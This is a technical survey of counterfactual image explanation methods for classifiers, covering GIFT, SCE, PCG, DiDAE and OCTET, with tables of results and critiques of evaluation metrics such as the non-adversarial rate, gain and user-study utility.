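TIME alters most of the picture on BDD100K street scenes. Its SimSiam similarity there was 0.77 and its split FID 76.2, compared with 1.00 and 6.3 for one version of ACE. One edit from "stop" to "move forward" removed the red lights and added motion blur. Both changes could plausibly affect a classifier that judges motion from a single frame, but the edit doesn't show which of them did.

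The learned words are also unreadable, because each is a list of numbers. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) gets readable text by optimising a prompt until the generated images strongly activate the classifier. A language model then writes a report on the class. The method needs no training data. However, images that strongly activate a class probably show many of its typical features at once, so the report may list features that the classifier doesn't need.

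### From edited pairs to a general rule

A counterfactual image explains one decision, and a developer may have to look through hundreds to notice a pattern. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, automate this work. Zablocki and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and the detailed results below are those of the February 2025 revision. GIFT has four stages:

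1. An existing method produces counterfactual images for many queries, about 100 in one experiment. For street scenes this is OCTET and for faces ACE.
2. A vision-language model compares each query with its counterfactual and lists the differences. It might note that the leftmost lane was clear and now contains a taxi.
3. A language model reads all the lists and proposes a few general factors. It knows the classes only as 0 and 1, so it can't guess the factors from their names.
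4. An image editor adds each proposed factor to new images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The decision model classifies the results.

Only the first and last stages involve the decision model. The two in between produce guesses, which the last stage tests.

Before editing any images, GIFT uses a filter that takes little compute to discard factors that have little to do with the decisions. A vision-language model checks whether each factor is present in 200 ordinary images, half from each predicted class. The filter then computes directed information (DI), which is the mutual information between the factor and the decision, divided by the entropy of the factor. DI is 0 if the two are unrelated and 100 per cent if you can tell from the decision exactly which images contain the factor. For faces and streets, GIFT tests only factors with a DI of at least 15 per cent.

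### Measuring the effect of a factor

After an intervention, every image exists in one version with the factor and one without it. If M is 1 when the decision model chooses class 1 and 0 otherwise, the causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average over all images of

M(version with the factor) − M(version without it)

A second measure, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS), is the share of images that get class 1 with the factor and class 0 without it. CaCE equals PNS minus the share of images that flip the opposite way. If the two measures are almost equal, nearly all the flips go in the same direction.

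For a classifier of "old" faces, adding or removing glasses gave a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of 16 per cent and a causal concept effect (CaCE) of 11.5 per cent. With 200 portraits, that means the classifier labelled 32 "old" only with glasses and 9 "old" only without them.

### Hidden rules, glasses and the left lane

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects of various colours and materials. They trained 12 classifiers, each to detect one kind of object, such as a cyan one. GIFT ranked the correct rule first in 11 cases. These are its proposals for one classifier that detects red metal objects:

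| Proposed factor | PNS (%) | CaCE (%) | DI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal object | 70.7 | 70.7 | 63.2 |
| Red object | 43.9 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| Metal object | 14.1 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Cube | 13.6 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Sphere | 11.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Rubber object | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.3 |

The one failure was with another classifier for red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but not the combination. When the researchers combined them by hand, the score rose to 61.6 per cent, well above the score for either one alone.

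Comparing the images in pairs was essential. When the describing model captioned each image separately, the language model found only 4 of the 12 rules. With descriptions of the differences between paired images, as few as three pairs could be enough.

For CelebA's "old" classifier, the language model proposed 27 factors, six of which passed the filter. A receding hairline had the highest DI, at 29.9 per cent, but a PNS of only 5.0 per cent. Glasses had the largest effect of any single factor, probably because glasses and age are correlated in the training data. Glasses were also StylEx's most influential attribute for perceived age. Combining glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes raised PNS to 28.9 per cent.

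For driving scenes, they used a classifier that Zemni and colleagues had deliberately biased. It predicts whether the car can turn right, and its training data taught it to answer "no" when there are vehicles on the left. Three factors for "no" had strong effects:

| Factor | CaCE (%) | PNS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51 | 53 |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45 | 47 |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27 | 29 |

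GIFT therefore found the planted bias. A person still has to recognise that the second factor is odd and the others are reasonable. The ranking doesn't separate the odd factor from the others well, because an edit that adds dense traffic everywhere also fills the left lane. Adding traffic only on the right would show how much of the first effect comes from the bias.

The edited pairs from the first stage were necessary to find the left-lane bias. *LANCE* (2023) had already used a language model to change one aspect of an image's caption at a time, then measured how the matching change in the image affected a classifier's accuracy. Its ideas for edits don't come from the classifier. When Zablocki and colleagues asked a language model to guess the turn-right classifier's biases from its class names, it didn't list the left lane. Captioning the images separately also missed it.

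### When the description names the wrong change

The describing model has no access to the decision model, so it may describe the most visible difference even if the classifier responded to a different one. For example, one of OCTET's edits moved the car ahead closer and made its brake light more prominent, but the describing model might mention only the distance. Zablocki and colleagues also found that the descriptions occasionally included changes that weren't in the images.

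Summarising many descriptions removes most random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If a generator usually changes two things together and the describer usually mentions only the larger change, the summary will also leave out the smaller one. The intervention can help catch such mistakes, because if the feature described doesn't affect the decision, editing it alone should rarely flip the decision, as happened with the receding hairline.

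An intervention can't recover a factor that nobody named. The describer for CLEVR had never learned to report changes of shape or size, so the researchers left out rules that depend on either. The 11 successes out of 12 therefore provide little evidence of how well GIFT handles changes its describer can't express.

The filter can also discard a real cause before the intervention. Grey hair had a DI of 12.3 per cent on the "old" classifier, so GIFT never tested it, although STEEX had flipped decisions about youth by changing the hair and eyebrows, which turned slightly grey. Rare features are even more likely to be discarded, because a factor present in only 4 of 200 images can't exceed a DI of 14.3 per cent, even if all four get the same decision. The coloured gleams on buildings that flipped the decisions of STEEX's driving classifier would probably be filtered out too, since few ordinary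 photographs contain them. A developer looking for such flaws should skip the filter, even though that means testing more edits.

Two methods try to link phrases to decisions without editing images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) emphasises the internal features that matter most to a prediction, then looks for matching phrases. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) introduced FaithTrace, which links each phrase to the classifier's feature space and measures the phrase's influence on the prediction there. Both should give fewer generic descriptions than matching phrases to the whole image. They depend on another model to translate between phrases and features, so a mistranslated phrase could appear influential.

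### When the editor changes more than the phrase

When we test a phrase by editing an image, we assume that the editor changes what the phrase names and little else. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and their CLEVR results give an idea of how often it fails.

A rubber object can never satisfy the rule "red metal object", so adding or removing one shouldn't affect the decision. But the PNS of "rubber object" was 10.6 per cent for the classifier in the table. Those flips must come from faulty edits or from the classifier's mistakes on edited images. Most of the flips went in one direction, so CaCE and PNS can agree closely even when such errors occur.

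Edits also sometimes fail to change the predicted class when they should. With a perfect classifier and a perfect editor, the true rule would score 100 per cent, because every image would get class 1 with the object and class 0 without it. The classifiers were 96 to 99 per cent accurate, yet the true rules scored only 24 to 72 per cent. The editor may have missed one of several metal objects, for example, or drawn a new object with the wrong material. The model that reports which images contain the object may also have made mistakes.

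The scores are therefore better for ranking factors than for measuring how much of a classifier's behaviour they explain, and even the ranking favours factors that are easy to draw. Glasses are easier to add convincingly than a receding hairline. Zablocki and colleagues suggest, based on the low scores for wrinkles and hairlines, that the "old" classifier doesn't rely heavily on any single attribute, but the editor may also have drawn those attributes badly.

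A similar cause could explain the nine portraits classified as "old" only without glasses. The editor repaints the area around the eyes to add or remove glasses, and it may add or smooth out wrinkles there. A simple control would be to repaint the same area without changing the glasses and count how many decisions flip. Subtracting those flips from the result would give a fairer estimate of the effect of glasses.

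The intervention step therefore tests the describer well but the editor poorly, because the editor produces the evidence. Repeating the step with a second, unrelated editor would help. So would pasting the feature into ordinary photographs without a generator, the same check needed for STEEX's gleams.

### Editing what an explanation cites

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model's explanations of its own answers to choose the edits. They first ask the model a question about an image, then ask for its reasons. A language model picks out up to two visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor alters them one after the other. The researchers then ask the original question again.

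In one example, a model identified the sport in a photograph as rugby and cited the oval ball as its reason. After the editing instruction replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered rugby and still cited an oval ball.

A model's answer can stay the same after an edit and still be correct. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, the tyres and windscreen are enough evidence for the same answer once the headlights are removed, but the new explanation must not cite the headlights. A judge, also a language model, therefore checks the answer and the explanation separately against the edited scene. An edit passes only if both fit.

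Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions, of which 80 concerned driving scenes:

| Model | Answer fits, first edit (%) | Explanation fits, first edit (%) | Both fit, all edits (%) | Both fit, driving questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 67 | 62 | 57 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 55 | 51 | 65 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
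| Pixtral-12B | 58 | 50 | 47 | 56 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 46 | 44 | 55 |

All six models failed at least 40 per cent of the time overall, and explanations failed more often than answers. The best model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The ranking is uncertain, particularly on the driving questions, where the 95 per cent interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 54 to 76 per cent. Replacing the language model that extracts features and judges the results lowered Gemini's overall score from about 60 to 54 per cent. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also found that the choice of this language model mattered most.

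Unlike GIFT, this test checks every edit automatically. More than 10 per cent of the pixels in the target area must change, and fewer than 30 per cent of the pixels elsewhere may change. The second limit is loose. A traffic light covers only a tiny part of a street scene, so an unintended change to one could easily pass.

The check also doesn't confirm that the edit matches the instruction. If the editor redrew the rugby ball but left it oval, enough pixels might change for the edit to pass. The judge relies on the description of the edit, so it would mark a correct answer as wrong. Such cases are probably uncommon. Two people reviewed 128 edits, and the automatic check agreed with them in 90 and 95 per cent of cases. The judge's verdicts matched theirs in 86 and 88 per cent of the edits they could score, about as often as the two reviewers agreed with each other. The review covered only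 Gemini's answers and one choice of judge.

A smaller experiment could be scored without a judge because the correct answers were numbers. Ding and colleagues edited the wheel axles of vehicles in 48 driving images and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count them. Its accuracy was 69.0 per cent on the original images and 34.5 per cent on the edited ones. The model may be giving the usual number for each type of vehicle instead of counting, though badly drawn axles would also lower the score.

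Ding and colleagues point out that passing the test doesn't prove an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could base its answer on the background of a photograph and then explain it by describing whatever object is in front, both before and after the edit. Editing features that the explanation doesn't mention would help detect this. If changing the background alters the answer while changing the cited object has no effect, the explanation has left out what the answer depended on.

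## The conflict between small edits and realistic edits

Most of the methods described so far penalise the distance between the edited image and the query image, because a small edit should be easy to read and should keep a realistic photograph realistic. This often works, but the smallest edit that flips a decision may reveal little about how the decision model usually decides, even if the edited image looks natural.

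### What the distance weight does

The effect of λ, the weight on the distance term, is easiest to see with a single number. Let z be the size of an edit, such as how far a mouth has widened, with z = 0 for the query image. Suppose the decision model's score for "smiling" is 3z − 2, so the query starts with a score of −2 and a probability of 12 per cent. The search is then

minimise over z: log(1 + exp(−(3z − 2))) + λz²

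The first term is the usual decision loss, written in terms of the score. The decision flips once the score passes zero, at z = 2/3. The minimum lies where a slightly larger edit would lower the decision loss by exactly as much as it raises the penalty:

3 / (1 + exp(3z − 2)) = 2λz

At z = 2/3, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.33λ, so they are equal when λ = 1.125. With a larger λ, the search converges before it reaches the boundary, so running it longer doesn't help.

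| λ | Size of the edit, z | Probability of "smiling" (%) | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 91 | yes |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 78 | yes |
| 1 | 0.71 | 53 | yes |
| 3 | 0.36 | 28 | no |

With λ = 0 there is no minimum, and the mouth keeps widening until the search runs out of steps.

The best weight also differs between images. If the query starts at −4 instead of −2, the decision flips only when λ is below 0.56. A weight low enough for the hardest images in a dataset therefore makes the edits to easy ones larger than necessary.

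### Where closeness helps realism

Closeness and realism don't always conflict. Jacob and colleagues removed the distance term from STEEX, and its edited portraits became both less realistic and less like the original person:

| Classifier | FID with the term | FID without | Same person with the term (%) | Same person without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 21.9 | 29.7 | 97.6 | 65.2 |
| Young | 26.8 | 45.7 | 96.0 | 37.0 |

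This is probably because the generator learned to produce faces only from codes like those its encoder produces. Codes far from these give worse images, so a penalty on distance also helps keep the images realistic. The FID figures may exaggerate the effect, because a large edit raises FID against the query images even if every face looks real.

### Natural-looking edits that exploit a quirk

The conflict appears when the search must choose between edits that all look real. Suppose a wider smile flips a decision after a change of 1 unit, and a faint change in skin texture flips it after 0.2. The squared distances are 1 and 0.04, so if the decision loss is the same, any positive weight λ on distance favours the texture edit. A generator that can produce both edits doesn't prevent this.

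Some researchers accept the overlap with adversarial examples. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents a method that follows the classifier's gradient through a generator's latent code, and describes the result as essentially an adversarial example on the data manifold. The method has no distance weight to tune. Users can also view the images between the query and the final edit, which should make the changes easier to see.

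Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, tried to measure how often natural-looking edits are adversarial. They used robust networks, whose internal features hardly respond to adversarial patterns. Their semantic margin is positive if an edited image lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's feature space. Robust FID is the usual FID computed with robust features. These are the results for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals:

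| Method | Pixel distance | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE, strong pixel-distance penalty | 0.73 | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98 |
| VSGD, no distance term | 1.49 | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92 |
| RSGD, follows the generator's geometry | 1.32 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96 |
| RSGD-C, also uses the classifier's features | 1.45 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94 |
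| PCG | 1.14 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95 |

REVISE differs from VSGD mainly by adding a distance penalty. The penalty improves realism as measured by ordinary FID, but it slightly worsens robust FID and lowers the semantic margin from −0.14 to −0.48. REVISE makes the smallest edits and flips the most decisions, but its images are the furthest from real examples of the target class. The two RSGD methods have much better FIDs, but their margins are close to zero, and Zaher and colleagues judged many of the resulting images to be natural-looking adversarial examples.

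PCG, their own method, builds a chain of latent codes from the query image to a real photograph of the target class. It adjusts the codes in between so that a robust network's features change as little as possible from one image to the next. It then lets the far end of the chain move and adds the decision loss there, with a weight that grows during the search. Periodically, it finds the image closest to the query that is already classified as the target class and makes that the new end of the chain.

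PCG's edits are larger than REVISE's in pixels but about nine times smaller in robust features (0.31 against 2.70). The scores favour PCG because it minimises distance in one robust network and several of the measures use other robust networks. PCG also measures distance in a different network from the classifier it explains, so if an ordinary classifier depends on brittle patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, PCG may leave them out.

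Asking whether an edit looks natural or comes from an attack is therefore not enough. Jeanneret and colleagues call real photographs that fool a classifier "natural adversarial examples", such as the one of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones. Red make-up on the cheeks made the classifier even more confident that the person was smiling. This flaw is worth knowing about because it occurs in a real photograph, not just in an edited image.

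### Asking for more than closeness

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* argues that the field has concentrated too much on image quality and small distances. It proposes three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for the explanations given by expert systems:

- **Fidelity:** the edit should be plausible, and the model should respond to it strongly, not just at one odd spot.
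- **Understandability:** the edit should change few meaningful features.
- **Sufficiency:** the user should get several different counterfactuals if the decision depends on several things.

By this standard, showing what the model relies on matters more than image quality. The smallest edit can also be the hardest to interpret. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, a clear change to the mouth explains more than faint changes to unrelated pixels, even though the faint changes stay closer to the original.

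Small irregularities in a model's output cause the problem with fidelity. Suppose the score along some edit is z + 0.1·sin(50z), a steady rise with a small ripple. An image that starts 0.1 below the boundary flips after an edit of 0.019, although the steady rise alone would require 0.1. The ripple also blocks larger edits, because it makes the score fall across 44 per cent of the range, and a search that follows the gradient gets stuck at the first peak. Averaging out the ripple removes both problems.

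The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which the same paper introduces, does this with a second network:

1. Train a smooth copy of the decision model that reproduces its outputs but changes more gradually.
2. Change the image through a diffusion filter as ACE does, but follow the copy's gradient instead of the decision model's.
3. Undo any change that an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph has already made, so that the new one has to show something else.
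4. Restore the original pixels wherever the edit has changed little. ACE does this only once, at the end.
5. Repeat until the original decision model gives the target class.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) describes how to train such a copy. The copy has the same architecture as the decision model, but its units respond more gradually. Training uses softened labels, blends of two images and adversarially altered images, all of which discourage abrupt changes in the output.

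### The non-adversarial rate and gain

The non-adversarial rate tests whether a flip carries over to another network. The researchers train a new copy of the decision model from different random starting weights and show it the edited images:

non-adversarial rate = flips that also occur in the copy / all flips

An edit that exploits an accident of the original weights should usually fail on the copy.

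Gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair a flawed classifier. Suppose a classifier has learned to look for a copyright tag that often appears on portraits of smiling people. If an edit removes only the tag and the classifier no longer answers "smiling", a simulated user with perfect knowledge labels the edited portrait "smiling" and adds it to the training set. After retraining, the researchers test the classifier on images in which the tag no longer goes with smiling:

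gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

An improvement from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy removes half the errors, so the gain is 50 per cent.

They compared SCE with older methods on several classifiers. In each cell below, the first number is the flip rate and the second the non-adversarial rate, both in per cent:

| Classifier | DiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 100.0 / 91.0 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
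| Blond hair | 92.0 / 64.1 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smile, with planted tag | 88.5 / 12.4 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Brightness of a square | 31.9 / 28.4 | 3.4 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
| Tumour tissue | 93.0 / 44.6 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

With the planted tag, DiME flipped 88.5 per cent of decisions, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips carried over. DiME therefore succeeded in about 11 of 100 attempts, compared with 94 for SCE. The gains in this test were 3.0 per cent for DiME, 37.8 per cent for ACE and 69.6 per cent for SCE.

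The non-adversarial rate can mislead when the flip rate is low. ACE scored 100 per cent on the squares but flipped only 3.4 per cent of decisions there. Multiplying the two rates gives a fairer comparison, and on the plain smile classifier it puts SCE last. About 97 per cent of ACE's attempts flipped both networks' decisions, compared with 91 per cent for DiME, 78 per cent for FastDiME and 75 per cent for SCE. SCE's advantage is therefore largest where the classifier has a planted flaw or the edit has to cover a large area.

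An ablation on the squares shows what each part of SCE contributes. The classifier is meant to judge the brightness of a small square but has learned to rely on the background. Diversity is 100 per cent if two counterfactuals for the same picture change unrelated features.

| Version | Flip rate (%) | Non-adversarial rate (%) | Diversity (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
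| No sparsity mechanism | 100.0 | 93.6 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| No smooth copy | 2.0 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| No block on repeated changes | 98.0 | 89.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |
| Full SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 93.4 |

The search almost never succeeds without the smooth copy. Forcing the counterfactuals to differ increases gain by only 3.5 points, although it greatly increases diversity.

### Whether the test favours SCE

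SCE searches for edits with one copy of the decision model, and the non-adversarial rate tests them on a different copy. But an SCE edit follows the gradient of the first copy and must also change the original model's decision, so it already works on two similar networks before the test, while edits from ACE and DiME need to work on only one.

The ablation is some evidence against a strong bias. Without the diffusion model, SCE still used its smooth copy, yet only 41.4 per cent of its flips carried over. The test of SCE without the smooth copy is uninformative because so few decisions flipped. Running ACE and DiME with the same smooth copy would give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report this.

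Gain is a separate check because the repaired classifier is tested on real or freshly generated images instead of edited ones. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) reran the methods on a blond-hair classifier that had learned to rely on apparent sex. SCE flipped both networks in 96.5 per cent of cases and DiME in 19.5 per cent, but their gains were much closer, at 23.4 and 16.0 per cent. These are single runs, but they suggest that the test on a copy exaggerates SCE's lead.

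Bender, who led the work on SCE, now partly agrees. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the test can't detect a meaningless pattern that fools every network trained on the same data. It says the masks and textures SCE paints on faces are such patterns and help explain SCE's high scores. The 2025 paper had presented a similar edit, a black outline around a face with an unchanged smile, as a second way to make the classifier detect less of a smile.

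The non-adversarial rate can also count a faithful counterfactual as a failure. This happens when the counterfactual exposes a dangerous quirk that the driving model has but its copies don't.

Gain has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on the experiment around the explainer. These are the gains from the two papers, in per cent:

| Method | Squares, 2025 | Squares, 2026 | Tumour tissue, 2025 | Tumour tissue, 2026 |
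|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 9.3 | 69.1 | −3.8 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 38.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 66.3 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 90.6 | 22.0 | 22.2 |

DiME's gain on the squares rose from 9.3 to 69.1 per cent, although the share of its attempts that flipped both networks stayed at 8 or 9 per cent. Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable edits may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. If so, a high gain shows that some edits were useful, but not that most were.

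### Making the edit as large as the data allow

Bender and colleagues no longer report FID or LPIPS and argue that closeness "rewards the wrong thing". Their new method, DiDAE, doesn't look for a small edit. It represents an image with the features of CLIP, a general-purpose network that connects images and text, and has a dictionary of directions in that feature space, such as one for hair colour. To explain a decision, it moves the image's features along one of these directions to the furthest point that any validation image reaches. A diffusion model then turns the result into an image.

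These edits are easy to see, but they can't show how much the image had to change to alter the decision. For a driving model, DiDAE might show that a nearer car leads to "stop", but not how near the car has to be.

Changing one feature at a time also makes some decisions harder to flip. Suppose blond hair and a feminine face each add 1 to the score for "blond", while dark hair and a masculine face each subtract 1. A blond woman scores 2, and darkening her hair brings the score to 0, which is on the decision boundary. Bender and colleagues observed this with their blond-hair classifier, where DiDAE flipped the decisions of both networks in only 58.9 per cent of cases. An edit that changes both features flips the decision reliably but doesn't show how much each one contributes.

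DiDAE still had the highest gain on that classifier, 35.5 per cent against SCE's 23.4. But its dictionary had just two directions, fitted to labels for blond hair (the correct feature) and sex (the planted spurious one), so DiDAE did not have to discover either feature.

### What a fixed vocabulary hides

A search can't identify a cause that it has no way to change, and it may find a convincing substitute instead. STEEX, for example, keeps the layout fixed, so it can change the brake lights of the car ahead but not the distance to that car. Suppose the score for "move forward" must rise by 2 to flip the decision, and that it rises by 4 for each unit of extra distance and by 1 for each unit of change in the brake lights. A search that can move the car needs only 0.5 units of extra distance. With the layout fixed, the search can still flip the decision by changing the brake lights by 2 units.

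The size of the edit is the only sign that the explanation is missing something. Running OCTET with and without changes to object positions can test this. If a much smaller edit flips the decision when objects can move, the explanation based on appearance alone was probably incomplete.

A larger vocabulary leaves fewer gaps but is harder to interpret. For photographs of freight and passenger cars on railways, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, each with an automatically assigned name. They ranked the directions by how many decisions flipped in the edited images, counting a flip only if the intended feature had also changed the right way. The names alone would have misled a user about directions such as "bin", which ranked first but changed the body of the railway car, and "tracks", which produced a view down a receding line, often with no car in it.

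Checking the edited images also changed the ranking of directions. One classifier of fireboats and lifeboats had a planted shortcut, the fireboat's water jet. When the researchers calculated effects without generating any images, a direction called "hertfordshire" seemed to flip 309 decisions and the water jet 444. After they checked the edited images, only 4 of the "hertfordshire" flips remained, compared with 92 for the water jet.

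Readable units save work because, if every edit along a direction has the same meaning, a person can judge the direction once instead of judging each image. With 2 directions, 5 classifiers and 500 edits for each combination, a person makes 2 judgements instead of 5,000. On the squares, this shortcut did not reduce the gain, which was 80.1 per cent, against 79.2 per cent with separate judgements. On the blond-hair classifier, the gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 per cent because the directions were less cleanly separated.

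A fixed vocabulary is worth its drawbacks for answering a specific question, such as whether a green light outweighs a stopped car in a model's decision, because it rules out most other changes. But it gives little reason to conclude that the model has no other flaws.

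## Whether the explanations help people find a model's flaws

The gain measure assumes that users judge every edited image correctly. People may overlook a change or draw the wrong conclusion from it, so the explanations also have to be tested with users. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of such tests with images, since most studies use tables of data. One of the few, the bird-teaching study by Goyal and colleagues, measured how well 26 participants learned the species, not whether they could find a flaw in the classifier.

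### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers often define understanding of a model as simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. Someone who thinks a driving model reacts only to the right-hand lane will predict wrongly when a car on the left changes the output. Testing these predictions requires no access to the model's inner workings and doesn't depend on whether people like the explanation.

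Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this idea into an experiment. Participants first study images along with the model's decisions and an explanation of each one. They then predict the model's decisions on new images, without explanations. A separate group does the same but never gets explanations. The usefulness of the explanations is

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

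A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Hiding them during the predictions is important because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a counterfactual image shows a traffic light turning red, a person can guess that the original decision was "move forward" without learning anything about the model.

### The OCTET user study

Zemni and colleagues adapted this protocol for OCTET, their method with movable objects. They used a turn-right classifier deliberately biased so that its decisions also depend on cars on the left. GIFT was later tested on the same classifier. The 40 volunteers were familiar with deep learning and filled in an online form. All of them saw 16 photographs with the classifier's decisions, and half of the volunteers also saw a counterfactual image for each photograph. All the volunteers then predicted the classifier's decisions for 12 new photographs, without counterfactuals.

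The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on half of them. A participant who always gave the correct driving answer would therefore match the classifier only 50 per cent of the time. The researchers used five versions of the form with different photographs, which made the result depend less on which photographs they chose.

At the end, participants described in their own words how the classifier behaved and said whether they had noticed a problem. Zemni and colleagues counted the bias as detected if an answer contained the word "left".

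| Group | People | Predictions that matched the classifier (%) | Used the word "left" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 20 | 70 | 65 |
| Without counterfactuals | 20 | 52.5 | 0 |

The counterfactuals raised the average from 6.3 to 8.4 correct predictions out of 12. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0028), but its size is uncertain. If the test was two-sided, this p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 29 percentage points. The group without counterfactuals did hardly better than chance, so they had learned almost nothing about the classifier's mistakes from seeing 16 decisions.

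The difference in bias detection is too large to be due to chance, even with groups this small. The keyword was also a reasonable measure of detection, because most of the 13 people who used it clearly wrote that a car on the left made the classifier rule out a right turn. One suggested a plausible cause, that the researchers had randomly mirrored training images without changing the labels.

The keyword is still imprecise. At least two of the 13 mentioned cars on the left but named something else as the classifier's problem. In the other group, one person wrote that the classifier would not turn right when the lane was free but there was a dense row of parked cars, which may be the same flaw described without the word "left".

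### What the study didn't compare

The result is good evidence that OCTET's images can help people find a flaw, but it comes from one classifier with one planted flaw. The flaw also suits OCTET, which can add and move cars. A flaw involving something its generator draws badly, such as a distant road sign, would be a harder test.

The group with counterfactuals also saw twice as many images. Each counterfactual has a known decision, the opposite of the original's, so these participants in effect had 32 labelled examples instead of 16. Giving the other group 16 more photographs, with the model's decisions on them, would show how much of the benefit came from the edits.

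No group received saliency maps either, although a map that highlighted the car on the left might have revealed this flaw just as well. Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods with 1,150 online participants on three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, it sorted leaves that are difficult for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. This table gives the utility of Grad-CAM, the best of the six methods on each task, and an uninformative map that marks conspicuous areas without using the classifier:

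| Task | Grad-CAM | Best saliency method | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet mistakes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

OCTET's utility by the same formula is 70 / 52.5 = 1.33, almost the same as Grad-CAM's on the biased husky classifier. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but saliency maps can clearly be a strong alternative when the flaw concerns which part of a picture matters. However, the classifier had got half of the photographs shown to OCTET's participants wrong, and no saliency method helped with misclassified photographs on ImageNet. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, also found that the maps sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm.

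Zemni and colleagues also didn't test a classifier without the flaw, which would have shown how often people see a problem that isn't there. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an unexpected explanation can't be sure whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. OCTET changes details throughout a photograph when redrawing it, so false alarms are a real possibility.

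### Bias tests without people

Before OCTET, researchers usually tested bias detection automatically, on faces. For example, Singla, Rodríguez and their colleagues trained smile classifiers on data in which only men smiled, then used an oracle network to count how often the counterfactual edits also changed the apparent gender.

These tests take few resources, have a known right answer, and can compare methods on thousands of images. Zemni and colleagues object that the tests leave out the person who has to notice the bias. An oracle checks for one attribute that the researchers chose in advance, whereas a user doesn't know what to look for. The smile, which is usually the most obvious change, can also distract a user but doesn't affect the oracle's check.

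DiVE's edits towards "smiling" changed the apparent gender in 22 per cent of cases. Someone who looked at 16 such edits, as many as in the OCTET study, would see only three or four in which the gender changed. To find the flaw, they would have to notice those few, suspect that gender affects the classifier, and not dismiss the change as a fault of the generator.

Zemni and colleagues cite their own result as support, because 35 per cent of the people who saw counterfactuals didn't mention the left side. But some of those people may have seen few edits that involved cars on the left, because the five versions of the form had different photographs. Counting the relevant changes in each version with an object detector would show whether people overlooked the evidence or saw little of it.

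### When a simple grid of images does as well

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment with a stronger comparison group. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They built two biases into the training data. Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, but mainly when leg position did not clearly distinguish them. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

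The researchers changed one property at a time to measure what the trained classifier relied on. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of its predictions, colour 7.1 per cent and block shape 3.9 per cent. Changing the background flipped 2.6 per cent, but in no consistent direction.

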